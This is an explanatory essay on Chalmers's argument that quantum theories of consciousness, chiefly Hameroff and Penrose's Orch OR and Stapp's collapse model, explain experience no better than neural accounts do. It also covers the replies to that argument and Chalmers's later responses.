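# Chalmers's objection that quantum theories of consciousness leave the explanatory gap open

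## The 1995 argument that quantum processes explain experience no better than neurons do

Quantum theories of consciousness attribute conscious experience to quantum events in the brain, while most neuroscientists look for its basis in the electrical and chemical signalling of nerve cells. The best-known quantum theories come from the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, working with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, and from the physicist Henry Stapp. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers objected that a quantum account of the brain explains experience no better than a neural account does. The Journal of Consciousness Studies published the paper and 26 commentaries on it, to which Chalmers replied in 1997 in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*.

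The objection depends on a distinction between explaining what a brain does and explaining why doing it feels like anything. Brains discriminate between stimuli, combine information, report on their own states and direct attention. Chalmers calls explaining such abilities the "easy" problems. He expects the details to take a century or two, but the method is clear, because finding the mechanism that performs a function explains the function. The hard problem is why physical processing comes with experience at all, meaning the felt side of mental life, such as the look of red or the sound of a clarinet.

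Easy problems can be solved by reductive explanation, in which the lower-level facts alone entail whatever needs explaining. Genes are one of Chalmers's examples. Biologists wanted to know what stores hereditary information and passes it on, and they found that DNA does. Someone who accepts this but objects that nobody has shown why DNA is a *gene* has misunderstood the word. But a person can accept a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, and still sensibly ask why any of it feels like something, without misunderstanding what "experience" means.

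Joseph Levine named this shortfall the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The first statement leaves nothing unexplained, because physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do everything that heat does. The firing of C-fibres may likewise explain what pain does, such as making people pull away from sharp objects, but it does not explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine thought the gap was a problem for materialism, the view that everything is physical, but he did not think it showed materialism to be false.

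Two ideas from quantum mechanics, superposition and collapse, recur in the theories Chalmers had in mind. An unmeasured particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. When someone measures it, only one of those states turns up. Physicists call this change the collapse of the quantum state. They disagree about what causes collapse, and some deny that it happens.

### The argument in four steps

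Chalmers makes his case in the fifth section of the 1995 paper, "The Extra Ingredient". With the opening premise in the fuller wording that he gave it in 1997, it goes like this:

1. A physical theory specifies structure and dynamics: basic physical structures, and principles for how they change over time.
2. Structure and dynamics at a low level entail only more structure and dynamics at higher levels, including the performance of functions.
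3. For any physical process, one can coherently conceive of that process happening without experience.
4. So no physical account, taken alone, tells us why there is experience.

The argument depends most on its third step. Without it, a critic could accept the claims about structure and dynamics and reply that experience is just more structure. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, restate this step using a "zombie", a creature whose behaviour and brain scans match a person's exactly but who has no inner life. If that description contains no contradiction, then the physical facts do not entail experience in the way that facts about DNA entail facts about genes, even if no zombie could actually exist.

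Chalmers agrees that experience arises from the brain, but denies that the physical facts alone entail it. He proposes to fill the gap by adding basic psychophysical laws to physics, which would link particular physical states to particular experiences. He compares this to what Maxwell and others did in the nineteenth century, when they found that they could not explain electromagnetism mechanically and added charge and electromagnetic forces to physics as fundamental. A quantum state might well figure in the right psychophysical law, and the 1995 argument only rules out that the quantum state explains experience by itself.

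### Four candidates for the extra ingredient

The four steps contain no reference to neurons, so the argument also applies to any other proposed physical process. Penrose had argued that mathematical insight depends on non-algorithmic processing, the kind that no computer program can carry out. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, this explains only how people do mathematics, which is a function. Why a non-algorithmic process should feel like anything is just as open a question as it was for an algorithmic one. Chaos theory might supply a new account of how cognition unfolds over time, but "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics". Chalmers also finds it hard to imagine what people who look to future discoveries in neurophysiology hope to explain beyond further functions, since nobody is going to find a "phenomenal glow" inside a neuron.

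Quantum mechanics is the last candidate Chalmers considers, and perhaps the most popular. He objects that quantum processes are "in the same boat as any other" when it comes to explaining experience. He also suspects that their appeal rests on a "Law of Minimization of Mystery": consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps the mysteries have one source. People often quote this line as the objection, but it is a guess about motives, and a theory that people hold for poor reasons may still be true.

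He concedes a good deal along the way. Quantum phenomena have unusual properties, among them indeterminism and nonlocality (correlations between distant particles that no local process accounts for). These might help to explain cognitive functions such as random choice and the integration of information, and Chalmers says that nobody can rule this out in advance. The theory he cites is the one that Hameroff, in *Quantum Coherence in Microtubules*, had put forward in 1994. Microtubules are hollow protein cylinders that help to organise the inside of a cell, and Hameroff proposed that consciousness emerges from quantum coherence in them, a condition in which many particles behave as a single quantum state. He matched features of consciousness with quantum properties:

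- the unified sense of self with coherence and nonlocality
- free will with indeterminism
- intuitive thinking with computation on superpositions
- loss of consciousness under anaesthesia with the disruption of coherence
- the passage from unconscious to conscious processing with collapse

Chalmers's concession covers the pairs that concern choosing, integrating and computing. It does not cover the transition to consciousness, which Hameroff pairs with collapse, because the pairing leaves open why collapse should produce experience. Hameroff raises a similar question about neurons when he asks whether researchers would understand consciousness any better even if they knew exactly which firing patterns go with which mental states. He then offers large-scale quantum states as a solution, and Chalmers in effect asks the same question about those.

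A footnote discusses a different kind of quantum theory: some interpretations of quantum mechanics on which consciousness itself causes collapse. Chalmers calls these interpretations controversial, but his point holds even if one of them is correct, because using consciousness to explain collapse assumes that consciousness exists. Such a theory might explain what experience does in the physical world, but not how it arises.

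### The same question put to a workspace and to a quantum state

Suppose someone looks at a ripe tomato and sees red. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and a global workspace through which they broadcast information to one another. Once information about the tomato's colour enters the workspace, the viewer can name the colour, remember it and act on it. Chalmers says the best available answer to why the viewer also experiences the colour is that the information is globally accessible. But the theory offers nothing further to explain why global accessibility should give rise to experience.

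Hameroff's 1994 paper contains a quantum version of the same case. Red light has a particular frequency, and if microtubules support coherent excitations with frequencies of their own, the experience of red might correspond to an excitation at a particular frequency. With good enough instruments, scientists could compare the frequencies in two people who are both seeing red. On this account, those people would have the experience because a unified quantum state in their brains is vibrating at that frequency. That leaves open why a unified vibration should feel like red, or like anything. Hameroff lists the laser among known coherent states of this type, and hardly anyone supposes that a laser has experiences. So the theory needs a further principle to explain which coherent states come with experience, just as the workspace theory needs one to explain why broadcasting does.

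The quantum account may have an advantage in explaining why experience seems unified, because a coherent quantum state is unified in a way that scattered firing neurons are not. Chalmers allows that physical facts can shed light on the *structure* of experience in this way. But such explanations assume that experience exists and then account for its structure.

### The reply that functions are all there is to explain

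Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), rejects Chalmers's question itself. He imagines a vitalist who accepts the biologists' accounts of reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair but insists that they have left out life. Nobody thinks this vitalist has found a hard problem of life, and Dennett sees no reason to take Chalmers's question more seriously. He lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, such as his delights and his feelings of foreboding, and finds that every item is the performance of some function or a disposition to perform one. He says that if all of these were subtracted, nothing would remain except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that there is an ineffable residue.

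Chalmers answered in 1997 that real vitalists did not argue as the imaginary one does. They doubted that a mere mechanism could reproduce or adapt, and did not ask why life came with reproduction and adaptation as something extra. When he introspects, he finds the visual field and the feel of emotion far more obvious than anything on Dennett's list. He also thinks the subtraction test proves too little, and borrows an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If hue is taken away from a colour, arguably nothing worth calling a colour remains, yet there is more to colour than hue.

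This exchange ends close to a stand-off. Chalmers admits that his arguments take experience as given, which is what Dennett disputes. He puts the burden of proof on Dennett because large majorities in informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, say that something more than functions needs explaining. The surveys show that Dennett's view is the more surprising one, but not that it is wrong. *Why are we still being hornswoggled?*, a later paper in Dennett's line, counters that every argument that consciousness is uniquely hard presupposes the point at issue, and that materialists keep trying to accommodate the hard problem only because they too feel the pull of dualist intuitions. This is the best form of the reply because it does not depend on what Dennett finds when he introspects.

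If Dennett is right, Chalmers's objection fails, but quantum theorists gain little, because any argument for quantum mechanics that starts from the claim that neurons can't explain experience fails too. The remaining question would be the ordinary empirical one of which processes better explain what brains do.

### The reply that experience is a physical state

Other materialists grant that experience is real and that our concept of it differs from any concept of a function, but hold that experience is identical with something physical. Tom Clark (1995), in *Function and Phenomenology*, argues that Chalmers creates the gap by saying that experience "arises from" brain processes, as if they produced it. If experience is a certain set of functions that carry information and control behaviour, then nothing arises and there is no link to explain. On this view, zombies seem coherent only to someone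 who already assumes that the identity is false.

Valerie Gray Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness* (1996), compares Chalmers to a "water-mysterian" who accepts all of chemistry but keeps asking why water is H2O. Her only advice to such a person is to change their concepts. She also denies that the identity is a brute fact. Science accepts only a few basic facts without explanation, such as gravitational attraction, and a fact about one sort of biological tissue would be a strange addition. She thinks the two sides disagree about what an explanation should do, and she doubts that more argument would help.

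Chalmers replies to both that nobody can work out from the physical facts that a given brain state is an experience. By contrast, anyone who has the concept of a gene and knows the physical facts about DNA can work out that DNA is a gene, and he thinks the same holds for water and H2O. The identity between brain states and experiences is therefore an axiom of the theory, inferred from correlations but unexplained. Elsewhere in science, only fundamental laws have that status. Chalmers says the identity theorist wants an identity that explains as much as a fundamental law would, without adding anything to what exists. He also denies that his question presupposes dualism, because one can drop the phrase "arises from" and ask why certain physical systems are conscious.

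The reply is stronger against the claim to have explained experience than against the identity itself. An identity that nobody can derive may still be true, which was roughly Levine's position in 1983. Many physicalists have since tried to explain why there would seem to be a gap even if the identity were true. They suggest that people think about their own experiences with special concepts that have no logical connection to the concepts of physics, so one state can seem to be two. Chalmers responded in 2006 that such concepts either create another explanatory gap or fail to explain the original one. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* supports him on this point, arguing that physicalists must treat consciousness as a kind of illusion and that there is "no stable middle ground". The 1995 objection does not depend on that conclusion, because it concerns explanation, and a physicalist who says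 that the gap lies in our concepts has agreed that the physical account does not close it.

At least one quantum theorist also makes the identity claim. In *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025), Danko Georgiev identifies conscious states with quantum state vectors, mathematical objects that represent the states of quantum systems and that no measurement reveals directly. On his account, the brain is what a mind looks like to outside observers. He concludes that because the brain does not produce experience, the hard problem never arises.

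Georgiev's position has serious difficulties because he accepts that physical particles are always sentient and that nothing can ever switch their experiences off. He therefore needs another account of general anaesthesia, which Hameroff had explained by the loss of coherence. He also inherits the combination problem, the question of how tiny experiences could combine into one unified experience. A theorist could avoid universal sentience by identifying experience only with, say, coherent states in microtubules. But the axiom would then concern a particular structure in living cells, and Hardcastle thought that sort of fact could not be brute. Chalmers likewise wants basic principles to be simple and universal enough to belong beside the laws of physics.

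Quantum mechanics does not close the gap in Georgiev's theory either. The theory avoids the hard problem by identifying mind with brain from the start, and Georgiev himself says a classical theory that does the same avoids it just as completely. Someone who appeals only to neurons can therefore make the same identification. On Georgiev's account, the quantum version's contribution is that quantum state vectors, like private experiences, are unobservable, whereas classical states are observable.

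## The 1996 answers from Hameroff and Penrose and from Stapp

The Journal of Consciousness Studies published two quantum answers to Chalmers in 1996. Hameroff and Penrose set out their theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, in *Conscious Events as Orchestrated Space-Time Selections* (1996). Stapp proposed that conscious events select among plans of action in the brain in *The Hard Problem* (1995), which he revised before the journal printed it. All three authors accept that experience needs its own explanation, which Dennett denies. Both theories connect each conscious event with a collapse, so both face the question of why a collapse should come with experience.

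### How Orch OR works

The Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how quantum states change, never reduces a superposition to a single outcome. Penrose thinks gravity does this. According to general relativity, mass bends space-time, so an object in a superposition of two positions also puts space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose holds that this superposition becomes unstable once the two shapes differ enough, and that it then reduces to one of them. He calls the process objective reduction (OR) because it needs no measurement or observer.

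A short formula gives the time that a superposition lasts:

T = ħ/E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, which roughly measures how much the arrangements differ. A superposition that involves more mass has a larger E and collapses sooner. An isolated electron's superposition could last an extremely long time, while a cat's would collapse almost at once.

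Hameroff and Penrose locate the relevant superpositions in tubulin, the protein that forms the walls of microtubules. Tubulin can change shape, and they suppose it can also be in a superposition of shapes. Some tubulins enter such a state, stay coherent and draw in others, until the whole group reaches the threshold and collapses. Each tubulin then has one definite shape, and the resulting pattern influences synapses through ordinary chemical and electrical signalling. Other proteins attached to the microtubules provide the "orchestration" by tuning the quantum oscillations before the collapse.

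In their central claim about consciousness, Hameroff and Penrose equate the superposed phase with pre-conscious processing and each orchestrated collapse with one conscious event, so a stream of consciousness is a sequence of collapses. They also hold that the selection among possible outcomes is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could produce it, which is a stronger claim than that it is hard to predict.

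### How many neurons a conscious event would need

Hameroff and Penrose use the formula to estimate how much of the brain takes part in one event. If the pre-conscious phase lasts 500 milliseconds, dividing ħ by that time gives an E of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. By their estimate of the gravitational self-energy each superposed tubulin contributes, it takes about 10⁹ tubulins to reach that total. They estimate that a neuron contains about 10⁷ tubulins. If 10 per cent of these take part, each neuron contributes 10⁶, and the event involves about 1,000 neurons.

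E is proportional to the number of tubulins, so a group ten times as large collapses in a tenth of the time. A group of 10¹⁰ tubulins would therefore reach the threshold in 50 milliseconds and, on the same assumptions, would occupy about 10,000 neurons.

These figures are model estimates, and nobody measured the collapses they describe. The share of tubulins taking part is an assumption, and lowering it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the first result from 1,000 neurons to 10,000. The threshold is Penrose's proposal, since physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity from which to derive it. The half second is also an input, so the calculation does not predict how long a conscious event takes to develop. It does show that the theory gives a number of neurons that a brain could plausibly supply, provided that a superposition can meet the very demanding condition of surviving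 for half a second in warm living tissue.

### The appeal to Whitehead

Someone could accept all of this physics and still ask why the collapse of some tubulins should feel like anything. Hameroff and Penrose turn to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who described the universe as consisting of "occasions of experience", events that have an experiential character. From him they take the idea that experience, or something from which consciousness derives, may be a basic component of reality. They then look for physical events that could be such occasions, and objective reduction is a natural candidate because it is instantaneous and, on Penrose's account, happens in the structure of space-time.

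Hameroff and Penrose say that Orch OR offers a "uniquely promising perspective" on the hard problem if conscious experience is intimately connected with the physics underlying space-time. This claim is more modest than Chalmers's 1995 objection might suggest, since it does not derive experience from gravity or from microtubules. But nothing in the formula for T supports the assumption that experience is connected with this physics. A critic who rejects Whitehead's idea could accept every number above and conclude that a great many collapses occur in the brain without anyone feeling them.

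Non-computability does not fill this gap, because a choice that no algorithm could produce might still happen without any experience. Chalmers had made the same point in 1995 about Penrose's account of mathematical insight. Non-computability still matters to Orch OR, because Hameroff and Penrose regard it as an essential feature of consciousness. Penrose thinks that the established laws of physics are computable, so he looks for the missing ingredient in collapse, the one place where he thinks those laws are incomplete. The argument from mathematics gives them a reason to choose objective reduction over some other physical process, but the reason to think that it involves experience has to come from Whitehead.

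Hameroff and Penrose must also explain which collapses involve consciousness, because if Penrose is right, objective reduction happens throughout nature, including in things that hardly anyone considers conscious. They restrict consciousness to an "appropriately organized" system that stays coherent until it reaches the threshold. This improves on Hameroff's 1994 proposal, which gave no criterion for excluding lasers.

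However, the organisation they describe sustains the superposition and connects its outcome to neurons, and both are functions. If experience is already part of fundamental physics, it is not obvious why a collapse should have to do something useful in a brain to become conscious. They could reply that every collapse has some rudimentary experiential character and that organisation turns this into consciousness as people know it, but they would then need to explain how.

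### Why Stapp thinks quantum mechanics is an exception

Stapp makes a bolder claim. Chalmers had said that no current theory answers the basic questions about experience, and Stapp responds: "But we do!"

Stapp agrees with Chalmers about classical physics. In the published version of *The Hard Problem* (1996), he describes the classical world as particles and fields governed by mathematical laws that don't refer to people or their experiences. From these laws one can deduce how particles form working objects such as driveshafts and propellers. In principle, one might also deduce all human behaviour and everything that happens inside a brain. Classical physics leaves out experience by construction, because its assumptions don't mention it.

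Stapp thinks quantum mechanics is different because of how it treats probability. The theory predicts that an observer will see one result *or* another, each with a certain probability. But the wave function, which represents the quantum state, develops coexisting branches for all the possible results. Stapp compares them to waves on a pond. All the waves are there at once, so the pond alone gives no basis for saying that one of them has a 30 per cent chance of being the wave that "happens", and something else has to select a result.

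Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ over what this is. David Bohm added a definite physical configuration guided by the wave, and Stapp compares this configuration to a surfer. Werner Heisenberg added actual events that turn possibilities into facts. Hugh Everett kept all the branches, and Stapp argues that Everett's interpretation therefore needs a separate stream of experience for each one. Stapp himself follows John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner in linking collapse to conscious observers. He considers this the most economical choice because the others all require things that nobody observes, such as Bohm's empty branches.

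The argument about probability shows at most that something must fix the outcome, which is less than Stapp needs. Bohm's surfer fixes it without being conscious. Many defenders of Everett also deny that their interpretation needs additional minds. Stapp nearly concedes the point when he writes that the quantum laws are incomplete until "consciousness, or some stand-in," is added. A stand-in that fixed outcomes without experience would complete the laws equally well.

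### Collapse as a choice between plans

In Stapp's model, an alert brain is always preparing a "template for action", a pattern of neural activity that represents a coordinated plan. Activity then spreads from the template to the rest of the nervous system, and the body carries out the plan. The brain builds templates from its representation of the body and its surroundings. A tennis player, for instance, imagines how he will strike the ball. Attention works similarly, except that the resulting action updates the representation.

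A classical brain would settle on a single template, perhaps because one pattern inhibited its rivals. Stapp argues, from an analysis of synapses, that quantum uncertainty prevents this. Without collapses, the brain would evolve into a superposition of several templates, each leading to different behaviour. He therefore postulates a collapse that selects one of them:

Ψ → PΨ

Ψ is the quantum state before the collapse, and P is a projection operator, which keeps the part of the state that has a certain property and removes the rest. To take a simplified case, suppose that a person is about to either raise an arm or leave it at rest:

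Ψ = aΨ(raise) + bΨ(rest)

If P selects raising, only aΨ(raise) remains. The standard quantum rule gives this outcome a probability of |a|², provided |a|² + |b|² = 1. The nervous system then raises the arm automatically.

Stapp brings in experience through a separate postulate, which pairs the collapse that selects the template for raising the arm with the experience of intending to raise it. More generally, the experience of intending an action corresponds to the physical event that tends to bring that action about. Unconscious processing then prepares the next set of templates, another conscious event selects one, and the cycle repeats. Stapp finds a precedent in William James, who wrote that people's acquaintance with reality grows by "buds or drops of perception".

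The collapse involves a large part of the brain at once. In a companion paper, *Chance, Choice, and Consciousness*, Stapp says that the collapse produces a new state of everything in the brain that is connected to consciousness, and that the feel of the event involves all of this as a whole. In *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* (2004), David Bourget accordingly finds that Stapp's theory has two complementary parts, an explanation of the unity of consciousness and an account of conscious will.

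Stapp places conscious events at the level of whole plans largely for evolutionary reasons. Consciousness can help an organism survive only if it affects the organism's behaviour, and choosing between plans affects behaviour far more directly than choosing between the states of a single neuron. Stapp therefore expects natural selection to favour brains in which conscious collapses occur at the level of plans. In this argument, he assumes that such collapses are conscious and uses evolution to explain where they happen.

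### What Stapp claims to explain about qualia

In the part of the paper he calls "Qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), Stapp uses his model to answer a series of questions about consciousness. He says consciousness is subjective because every thought includes a "fringe", a background sense of one's situation and purposes, and the feeling of being an "I" belongs to this fringe. Consciousness is fleeting, he says, because a thought is an event, whereas matter is a lasting set of tendencies for events to occur. These answers might be right about the structure of experience, but they assume that experience exists.

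Stapp's answer to why consciousness exists is "Because the laws of physics demand it." He argues that quantum theory would have no empirical meaning without events that turn possibilities into actual outcomes. He also says that a quantum account can explain consciousness because it includes such events. But the first argument requires only an event that fixes the outcome. The claim that someone *feels* this event comes from the postulate that collapses are paired with experiences, so Stapp has assumed the connection that Chalmers wanted explained.

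The pairing also explains more about intentions than about colours. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the model implies that a collapse updates the brain's representation of its surroundings to include a red object. This gives a reason why the person's experience would be of a tomato, but not why red looks the way it does. Stapp does not address the latter question in his answers.

Stapp has more to offer on the easy problems. Baars had listed findings that any theory of consciousness should fit, including that people are conscious of only one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus at a time. Stapp explains this by saying that a template must contain a single coherent picture of the surroundings, so the brain has to resolve the ambiguity before a conscious event can occur. This takes longer when two interpretations are closely matched. The explanation is sensible, but it relies on competition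 between neural patterns, and Stapp allows that a classical brain could use such competition to reach a single template.

### What brings about the conscious event

Both theories pair collapses with conscious events, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* distinguishes them by how they use quantum theory and by the level of the brain they describe. The main difference for the hard problem is what causes the collapse. In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, it happens when a physical threshold is reached. A physicist who knew the amount and distribution of mass in superposition could calculate roughly when the collapse would come without knowing anything about consciousness.

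Stapp has no comparable formula. The Schrödinger equation does not determine when a collapse occurs or which alternatives it selects between, so Stapp postulates collapses between templates and, from the start, pairs them with conscious events. Chalmers describes this as a view on which consciousness causes the collapse, but Stapp says one can also regard the conscious event and the brain event as two aspects of a single event.

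Hameroff and Penrose assume the gravitational threshold, long-lasting superpositions in tubulin, and an experiential component in fundamental physics. They also assume that an orchestrated collapse is the kind of event in which this component becomes consciousness. They use the physical assumptions to derive a relation between how long the pre-conscious phase lasts and how many neurons are involved. Stapp assumes that collapses select templates and that each such collapse has a conscious counterpart. He derives from this that conscious events affect behaviour and that their content matches the plan or update that the collapse selects.

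The difference also affects how each theory could fail. If experiments showed that gravity does not cause collapse, Orch OR would be wrong, whatever one's view of the hard problem. Stapp's theory does not depend on gravity. In his basic model, the choice between templates follows the usual quantum probabilities, although he suspects that the apparent chance has a deeper cause. An experiment that confirmed those probabilities would therefore not distinguish his model from one in which the same collapses happened without any experience.

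## Chalmers's 1997 reply and his later work on collapse

Chalmers's 1995 paper claims that quantum theories explain experience no better than neural ones. People sometimes cite *Moving Forward*, his 1997 reply, for this claim, but the reply narrows it. Chalmers explains that he was mostly criticising reductive theories, which hold that quantum mechanics can account for experience although neurons cannot. He writes of the commentators in the journal, "None of the current contributors offer that sort of account." Most of those who appeal to physics treat experience as fundamental and ask how it connects to what physics describes. He says that his earlier criticism does not apply to such proposals, and that nobody can rule them out in advance.

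Chalmers still thinks the argument defeats any attempt to derive experience from quantum physics. But a theory that adds a basic link between collapse and experience is not such an attempt, so the argument does not apply to it.

Chalmers also says that Hameroff and Penrose's earlier work had given him the wrong impression that they wanted to explain consciousness entirely by quantum activity in microtubules. The mistake was understandable, since Hameroff had proposed in 1994 that consciousness emerges from quantum coherence. In a memoir, *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), Hameroff recalls that before he read Penrose, someone asked him how computation in microtubules would explain love or pain. He had no answer, and he says he was a reductionist at the time.

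### What Chalmers still asks of Orch OR

Chalmers now reads Orch OR as a psychophysical theory, in which each collapse at the gravitational threshold comes with a simple event of experience. He calls this intriguing but notes that Hameroff and Penrose postulate the link and then spend most of their paper on the physics. He would like to see the precise laws. He says a finished theory would let us derive an exact description of a system's experiences from those laws and the physical facts about the system, and that no existing theory allows this.

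Orch OR is far from meeting that standard. Its formula relates the duration of a superposition to its gravitational self-energy, but two collapses with the same energy might be different experiences, such as seeing a tomato and having a toothache. The laws would therefore have to depend on something else, presumably the pattern of tubulin states.

Hameroff's later article *Funda-Mentality* moves in this direction by proposing that each collapse selects both a pattern of tubulins and a corresponding "experiential geometry" in space-time at the Planck scale, around 10⁻³³ centimetres. On his account, when someone glimpses a familiar face, the possibilities Amy, Betty and Carol coexist in the microtubules for 25 milliseconds, and then a collapse leaves only Carol. This describes recognition, a function that Hameroff grants ordinary neural computation can partly explain. He does not say which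 geometries go with which experiences, so nobody could use the proposal to work out what seeing Carol is like.

Chalmers also asks how structure at the quantum level could match the structure of experience, such as the arrangement of colours and shapes in a visual field. The best matches he knows of are between experience and the information the brain processes, and he is not convinced that this processing depends on quantum mechanics.

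His remaining request concerns the combination problem, or how "billions of microscopic events of experience" could yield a single complex consciousness. This wording misdescribes Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose count the collapse of about 10⁹ tubulins as one conscious event, so there are no separate tubulin experiences within it to combine. For events lasting 25 milliseconds, the figure is 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, but only 40 such events occur per second.

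This answer works only if tubulins in thousands of cells share one quantum state. Hameroff suggests that gap junctions, direct channels between neighbouring cells, may make this possible. If each cell's tubulins collapsed separately, Chalmers's original question would still be unanswered.

The theory must also explain why a person has one stream of consciousness. Hameroff estimates that a 25-millisecond event involves about 20,000 neurons. A brain with 100 billion neurons has room for five million such groups, and the formula allows many of them to collapse at about the same time. If some precursor of experience belongs to space-time at the Planck scale, as Hameroff proposes, each collapse also covers an enormous number of Planck-scale regions, so the combination problem reappears at a lower level.

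The estimate of 20,000 neurons is less secure than it looks. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose assumed 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, with 10 per cent taking part. In the memoir, Hameroff uses 10⁹ tubulins per neuron, with 0.1 per cent taking part. Both choices give 10⁶ participating tubulins per neuron. The estimate stayed the same only because a hundredfold increase in the number of tubulins was offset by a hundredfold decrease in the share taking part.

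### Stapp and the quantum zombie

Chalmers is warmer towards Stapp, whose theory he calls perhaps the most sophisticated version of the view that consciousness causes collapse. He jokes that he leans towards such interpretations about two days a week, towards Bohm's on Sundays and towards Everett's the rest of the time. But he thinks Stapp has left out half of the theory.

Stapp describes how conscious events affect the brain, but he says much less about which brain states give rise to conscious events. If experiences cause collapses, he cannot just say that experience occurs wherever a collapse does, because the theory needs an independent way to tell when an experience is present. In his 1993 book Stapp connected experience with "top-level processes" in the brain, but Chalmers thinks the theory would fit almost any criterion. He allows that this may be a virtue, because people who disagree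 about the physical basis of consciousness could all adopt Stapp's account of what consciousness does.

Chalmers's other point concerns zombies. Stapp had argued that their possibility makes experience superfluous in classical physics. Chalmers replies that Stapp's theory allows a zombie too. On Stapp's view, a physical state P gives rise to an experience E, which brings about a collapse C:

P → E → C

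One can also conceive of a world in which P brings about C directly. In that world, the same collapses select the same plans and people's bodies move in the same ways, but nobody experiences anything. Chalmers calls an inhabitant of that world a "quantum zombie".

Interactionists, who believe that nonphysical experience affects the physical world, have a reply that Chalmers finds reasonable. In the actual world, E consists entirely of experience. Removing the experience leaves only an empty place in a causal diagram, which cannot cause anything. The zombie world shows that something else could have filled the same causal role, but not that experience has no effects in the actual world.

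However, someone who thinks that physical events have only physical causes can also give experience a causal role. Chalmers draws on Bertrand Russell's idea that physics describes things only by their causes and effects. To have mass, for example, is to resist acceleration in a certain way. Something must do the resisting, and its inner nature might be experience or some precursor of experience. Experience would then have effects without any gap in the physical laws. So Stapp can give experience a causal role, but he does not need collapse to do it.

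Stapp's theory may still have an advantage with the combination problem. On the Russellian view, human experience must be built from the inner natures of countless particles, whereas in Stapp's theory one large event in the brain can carry the whole experience. Chalmers says this may be the greatest virtue of quantum interactionism, though he wonders why a single event should have such complex content.

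The zombie also raises a problem for Stapp's evolutionary argument. In *Science of consciousness and the hard problem* (1996), which predates Chalmers's reply, Stapp argues that consciousness can speed up brain processing and so help conscious organisms survive. An organism without collapses might well be slower, but a quantum zombie would have the same collapses and think just as fast. The argument therefore shows at most that collapses are useful.

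According to Bourget in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*, by 1999 Stapp held that the will controls how often collapses happen, rather than choosing their outcomes as he had earlier proposed. This relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement makes a system less likely to change. On his account, a person could make an effort to hold on to a plan that the brain would otherwise lose.

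Bourget objects that this conflicts with Stapp's explanation of the unity of consciousness, which requires conscious states to correspond to quantum states of the brain. Intentions would then correspond to brain states too. If intentions determine when collapses happen, a physicist who knew the brain states could predict those collapses without mentioning the will. Stapp had rejected classical physics for making the will superfluous in this way. The laws Chalmers asks for would make the problem worse, because they would specify exactly which brain states go with which intentions. Stapp could answer, as the interactionist does, that experience may be a real cause even if one can make the predictions without mentioning it. But then his argument against classical physics would fail for the same reason.

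Bourget also finds a problem with the timing. Suppose that someone wants to lift a finger, and that the brain keeps drifting between lifting it and leaving it still. The will can take effect only when a collapse produces the right plan. Experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet suggest that people have about 100 milliseconds between feeling an urge to act and becoming committed to the action. People can distinguish conscious events only if they are at least 20 to 50 milliseconds apart, which leaves time for two to five collapses. If each collapse has an even chance of going the right way, the chance that they all go wrong is between (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, and (1/2)², or 25 per cent. People fail to move a finger as they intend less often than even the lower figure.

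The result depends on the odds being even, which Bourget considers the best case for a choice between two open options. If the brain already strongly favoured the intended movement, failures would be rare, but the will would contribute little.

Bourget's last objection reduces the advantage Chalmers saw in Stapp's theory. Brains constantly interact with their surroundings, so a collapse that covers everything entangled with the brain also covers many particles outside it. While a neural theory must explain how separate events add up to one experience, Stapp must explain why so much of what takes part in the collapse is left out of the experience.

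### Why new physics would not help

Penrose expects a future theory of quantum gravity to explain collapse, and one might hope that it would explain experience too. Chalmers addresses this kind of hope in his reply to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who had suggested that understanding consciousness will require a radically new theory of space.

Chalmers asks why physicists would adopt such a theory. If they needed it to explain observations of the external world, it would be another account of mathematical structures and how they change. Physicists have already moved from Euclidean space to four-dimensional space-time and to infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, in which they represent quantum states, without explaining why there is experience. If they instead introduced a new property only to accommodate experience, no external observation would require it. They would be adding experience,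 or a precursor of it, to the fundamental constituents of the world, which is what Chalmers recommends.

McGinn had also suggested that a concept human minds cannot form might connect brains to experience. Chalmers replies that if the concept is about structure and function, it will leave the same gap as other such concepts. If it isn't, he argues, physics does not entail the facts the concept describes, because physics deals only in structure and function.

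This reply is partly a matter of definition, because Chalmers would count any future theory that explained experience as adding something to physics. But that does little to help Penrose, because a theory of quantum gravity that only gave the threshold for collapse would describe structure and dynamics in the ordinary sense.

### Whether basic laws solve the hard problem

Chalmers's alternative is to accept basic psychophysical laws. The philosopher Eugene Mills objected that such laws leave the hard problem unsolved, because they are only sophisticated correlations, and finding correlations was always an easy problem. He compared using them as an explanation to saying that a sheep is black because it belongs to the class of black things.

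Chalmers answers that Mills has defined the problem so that nobody could solve it. He agrees that there is no solution if a solution must show how physical processes constitute experience, and he calls this the "impossible problem". His own hard problem asks how and why experience arises from physical processes, and he thinks that laws can answer it, as Newton's law of gravitation explains why an apple falls. Newton's critics complained correctly that he had not explained why gravity exists, but he had still explained a great many events by one simple principle. By contrast, saying that a sheep is black because it belongs to the class of black things explains nothing, since belonging to that class is no simpler than being black.

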